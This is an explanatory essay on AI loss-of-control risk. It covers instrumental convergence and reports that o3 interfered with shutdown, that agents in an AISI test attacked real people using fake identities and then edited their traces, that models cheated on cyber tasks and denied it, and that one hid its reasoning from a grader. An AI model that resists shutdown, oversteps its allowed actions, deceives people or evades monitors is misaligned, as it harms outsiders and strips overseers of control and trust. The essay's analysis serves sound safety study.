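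This alone would not make the robot an enemy. In the longer argument Swoboda and colleagues describe, the trouble starts because people find it hard to specify what they want. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. Someone who had given an AI system a slightly wrong goal would try to correct the goal or switch the system off. The system would resist, because either step would stop it from achieving its original goal. If it had also made itself far more intelligent than people, it would probably succeed.

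Staying in operation suits many goals because it leaves an agent more outcomes to choose from. Suppose switching an agent off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among nine others. If someone picked its goal at random, so that each of the ten outcomes was equally likely to be the one it ranked highest, staying on would be the better choice for nine goals out of ten. With n outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the share is n ÷ (n + 1), which rises as n increases. Turner, the researcher who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, proved a more general result with several colleagues in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

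One objection is that developers do not pick goals at random. A company can train a model to stop when told to, so the risk depends on how common power-seeking is among the goals that such training produces. Turner himself has since warned against using theorems about perfect optimisers to predict how trained language models will behave. Most tasks are also small. An agent booking a train ticket gains nothing from more computing power, and trying to get it would delay the booking.

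Richards and colleagues add that a superintelligence would recognize that it depended heavily on people for power and chips, and would try to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make oxygen. Oddly, they thereby accept that a system without drives would protect whatever its goals required. Their argument is also only slightly reassuring, since farmers preserve cattle for their own use, and the system would lose this reason to preserve people once machines could do their work.

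Instrumental convergence therefore gives a reason to expect resistance from systems that have ambitious goals, can plan, and did not learn in training to accept correction. Experiments can test whether real systems meet those conditions. In May 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100. Training a model to finish its tasks could easily produce this behavior. Fear of death seems an unlikely explanation, since a one-sentence instruction mostly stopped the interference. Still, 7 in 100 is a high failure rate for a direct instruction to allow shutdown.

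### The scientific evidence on AI consciousness

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues proposed a way to assess AI systems for consciousness without relying on what the systems say about themselves. A model trained on human writing can describe feelings convincingly whether or not it has any, so they looked at how systems process information. They drew up 14 indicators based on what leading scientific theories of consciousness would require of a machine. A system with more of the indicators is a stronger candidate for consciousness, but they set no passing score.

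Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes run in the brain at once, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace of limited capacity that broadcasts it to all of them. A language model has something like a broadcast, because each of its layers reads from a shared stream of numbers and writes back to it. But the stream is wide enough to carry everything the layers produce, so information does not compete for a place in it. Whether the model has a workspace depends on how strictly one reads the theory.

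Other indicators concern whether a system can monitor the reliability of its perceptions or predict how its actions will change what it perceives next. Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

That assessment is now more than three years old. Today's agents combine a language model with stored memories, tools and a planning process, so they look more like the architecture that global workspace theory describes. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2024 that if the theory is true, such agents might already be conscious or could become conscious with modest changes.

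The method assumes that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, which many scientists doubt. Suleyman thinks consciousness probably needs a living body. Supporters of integrated information theory believe consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, so an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, whatever program it ran. Experiments on people have not settled which theory is right. Researchers can at least check theories of human consciousness against what people report experiencing. They have no comparable check for theories of machine consciousness, because a chatbot's reports may only reflect its training.

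Whether AI systems are conscious would matter greatly for how people ought to treat them, but much less for the harm they might do. Of the 14 indicators of consciousness, the most relevant to danger is agency, which researchers can observe without settling whether the systems experience anything.

### What happened in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI agents can attack computer networks. It gives an agent a simulated network and asks it to retrieve a protected piece of data. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs of one such test took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute counted 19 such actions, of which 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

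In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used those identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent deceptive messages to other people. Separately, one agent left public messages inviting other agents to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

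The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the most they could do. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI acknowledges that these choices partly enabled the behaviour, but adds that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

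In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports that Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The company described the conduct toward the maintainer as "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). A company has a strong incentive to play down such conduct by its own product, so the admission carries some weight.

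LeCun's comment that the Hugging Face agents were doing what people had asked is about half right when applied to Mythos 5. People had given it the goal of retrieving the data, but it used deception that nobody had asked for and that its operators would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", which suggested it might have mistaken them for characters in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that possibility at AISI by replaying the attack.

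They stopped the record of the run just before the agent submitted its code. Then they added facts to the summary the agent was working from, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. None of the replays used the real internet. In some, they let the model continue while a separate program simulated the outside world's responses. In others, they asked the model directly whether the attack was allowed.

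With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every replay, even with 16 added facts. After the team added instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The gap between answers and actions bears on LeCun's premise that language models cannot predict the results of what they do. Mythos 5 predicted the relevant result correctly when asked but did not act on the prediction. Six of the seven models in this part of the study showed the same gap, so a safety test that consists only of asking a model what it would do could miss the problem.

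The models often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI character planted in the test, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the team found supported the conclusion that the target was not real, which allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive was to finish the assigned task. They say their evidence about the cause is indirect because they do not know how Anthropic trained the model.

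One could object that the replays were simulations, so a model that treated the maintainer as unreal was correct. This is a serious problem for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers left out of the replays because it so often recognised them as artificial. It is a smaller problem for Mythos 5, which rarely concluded that the responses it received were fabricated. The objection does not apply to what happened in July, when the maintainer was real.

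### How common such conduct is

To check whether the July run was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 more simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Each model received a hacking challenge with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the reasons it gave when it did not complete an attack.

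| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
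| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack would be wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 usually reasoned that it would not work, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's dispositions might have attacked.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues do not think their data can distinguish between these explanations.

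Other tests have had mixed results. In July, AISI found that all five leading models it examined cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI also found that neither Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same family, nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage AI safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

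Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The total overstates how rare such incidents are, because only 9.2 million transcripts showed signs of internet access, and Claude itself reviewed those. Even so, four cases in millions suggest that most runs involve no serious attack on outside systems.

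The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, covers a wider range of research. The experts found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. They judged that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously. The report came out in February, before the summer's incidents.

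Nearly all of this evidence concerns models using harmful means to pursue goals that people had set. Researchers have found much less evidence of models having lasting goals of their own that they pursue across tasks. This distinction may matter little to someone harmed by an agent, but it is very important for forecasts of extinction, because an agent whose only goal is to finish a task has no reason to continue once the task is done.

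### Cyber ability and the December announcement

According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attack ranges in May 2026. It succeeded in six of 10 attempts on one range and three of 10 on the other, which no model had solved before. Success against a simulated network does not guarantee success against a company whose security staff are watching. By the summer, though, agents had also reached real targets, at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's evaluations.

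On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is used to keep messages secret and verify identities, so an attacker who could exploit a weakness might be able to read private data or impersonate a bank. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

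Both companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

The discovery shows ability but provides no evidence about misalignment, because people set the task and disclosed the result responsibly. It falls within the exception LeCun makes for mathematics and software, but banks, hospitals and power companies depend on both for their defences.

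### The distance to a threat to humanity

People could misuse such abilities without any AI system acting against instructions. Swoboda and colleagues treat biological and chemical weapons as the gravest form of misuse. They cite a 2022 study that found that a program for designing medicines could instead propose thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Chatbots may also give more people access to expert knowledge about dangerous diseases. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and his colleagues noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

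Someone with a design for a weapon still has to make it and spread it without being caught or killed. Even then, killing everyone would be very difficult. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 1% to 5% of the world's population. A deliberately designed disease could be worse, but few groups have any reason to want everyone dead, including themselves. Misuse is therefore the more immediate route to mass casualties, but it is less clear how it would lead to extinction.

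The danger in loss of control comes from systems that people cannot stop or correct. The July test gives some idea of how much is missing.

| What a lasting loss of control would probably require | What AISI observed in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Harmful steps that nobody requested | Yes, in 10 of 122 runs |
| Deceiving people successfully | Several attempts; the maintainer refused the code |
| Cooperation between agents | A little; later agents used what an earlier one had left |
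| Escape from the computers running the agent | No attempts |
| Continuing after people try to stop it | No; staff ended every run within an hour of the alert |
| Control of power stations, chip factories or weapons | No |

The first three rows would have been largely hypothetical a few years ago. The last three, which would make such conduct a threat to humanity, are absent. AISI's staff switched the agents off easily, but they had taken up to three days to notice what was happening. They had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, and found out when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers.

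The systems now in public use therefore still look incapable of causing extinction, but the capability claim is wrong if it also means that they cannot plan, deceive or attack without being asked.

### Whether human failings are always to blame

Some critics argue that AI is dangerous only in combination with human weakness. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. Frailty includes ignorance, carelessness, greed and malice in the people who design, use or regulate AI. On this view, if every route to catastrophe needs at least one of these failings, people can prevent catastrophe by correcting them. Society has other good reasons to correct them, so it need not spend much on studying superintelligence.

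The July test seems to fit, because people opened the internet connection, switched off the safeguards, misconfigured some of the instructions and failed to monitor the test. AISI has since tightened internet access and begun to introduce live monitoring, neither of which requires explaining a machine's motives.

But models behave very differently in the same test, and the failings of the people running it cannot explain why. In the 100 scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues built, the rate of attempted delivery ranged from 60% to zero across eight models, although people had set up the test in the same way for each. The difference therefore came from the models, though their awareness of the test may have caused part of it.

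A defender of the argument can reply that Mythos 5's faults also come from human error, because Anthropic made mistakes in training it. Swoboda and colleagues think this reply saves the argument but leaves it empty. If every undesirable result of technology counts as human frailty, then "correct human frailty" just means "prevent undesirable results". Anthropic would still have to find out what went wrong in training, which is the kind of research the argument was supposed to show was unnecessary.

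They add that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. People learn from accidents with most technologies, but a mistake with a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

### Whether people will get a chance to stop

The other argument for safety is that even if a dangerous system is possible, people would intervene in time. The psychologist Steven Pinker recommended not building a malevolent all-powerful computer. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and turn it off. By 2023, however, he was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse.

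The most detailed version is the set of checkpoints that Richards and colleagues described, such as automated mines and access to weapons. They add that robotics is developing much more slowly than software because factories, unlike programs, can't be copied instantly. They also consider whether a superintelligence might persuade people to build power stations or use weapons for it. In response, they propose training people to resist today's scams and manipulation, but the experiments on persuasion suggest that people are poor at noticing when an AI's claims are false.

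Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these checkpoints would fail. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. This is a strong reply if such a system exists, but much of its strength comes from defining superintelligence as something that outperforms people at nearly everything, including planning and hacking. Any such system would get past most barriers people can imagine. The reply is less informative about systems that are superhuman at writing code but unreliable elsewhere, which better describes what companies are building now.

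For systems of that kind, several imperfect checkpoints could give good protection, provided they do not all fail for the same reason. If five checkpoints each have an 80% chance of stopping a dangerous system and they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. If they always fail together, for example because the system behaves well whenever it detects a test, the chance is 1 in 5.

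Some of the evidence from 2026 suggests shared causes. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid excuses in a model's written reasoning could mislead the programs that monitor it. For example, an attack looks acceptable if the model claims that the targets are simulated. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in one training episode, Mythos Preview reasoned about how to hide its actions from the program grading it but left that reasoning out of its written notes. The article also reports that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that Anthropic considered the final model greatly improved.

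People also let checkpoints lapse as they come to trust a system. AISI admitted it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and probably its greatest alignment-related risk so far. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains this with the company's comparison to mountaineering. Climbers follow an expert guide to places where they would never follow a novice, so the expert's rare mistakes can be worse.

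Swoboda and colleagues have more faith in a checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence. To use it, people would have to recognise that the next system was dangerous, and competing companies and countries would have to agree not to build it. The danger is hard to recognise because models have gained abilities their developers did not predict, and it is harder still to recognise if a model behaves differently when tested. Agreement has also been slow. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. In September 2026 several chief executives endorsed a slower pace, and the first figure Anthropic offered was 14 days.
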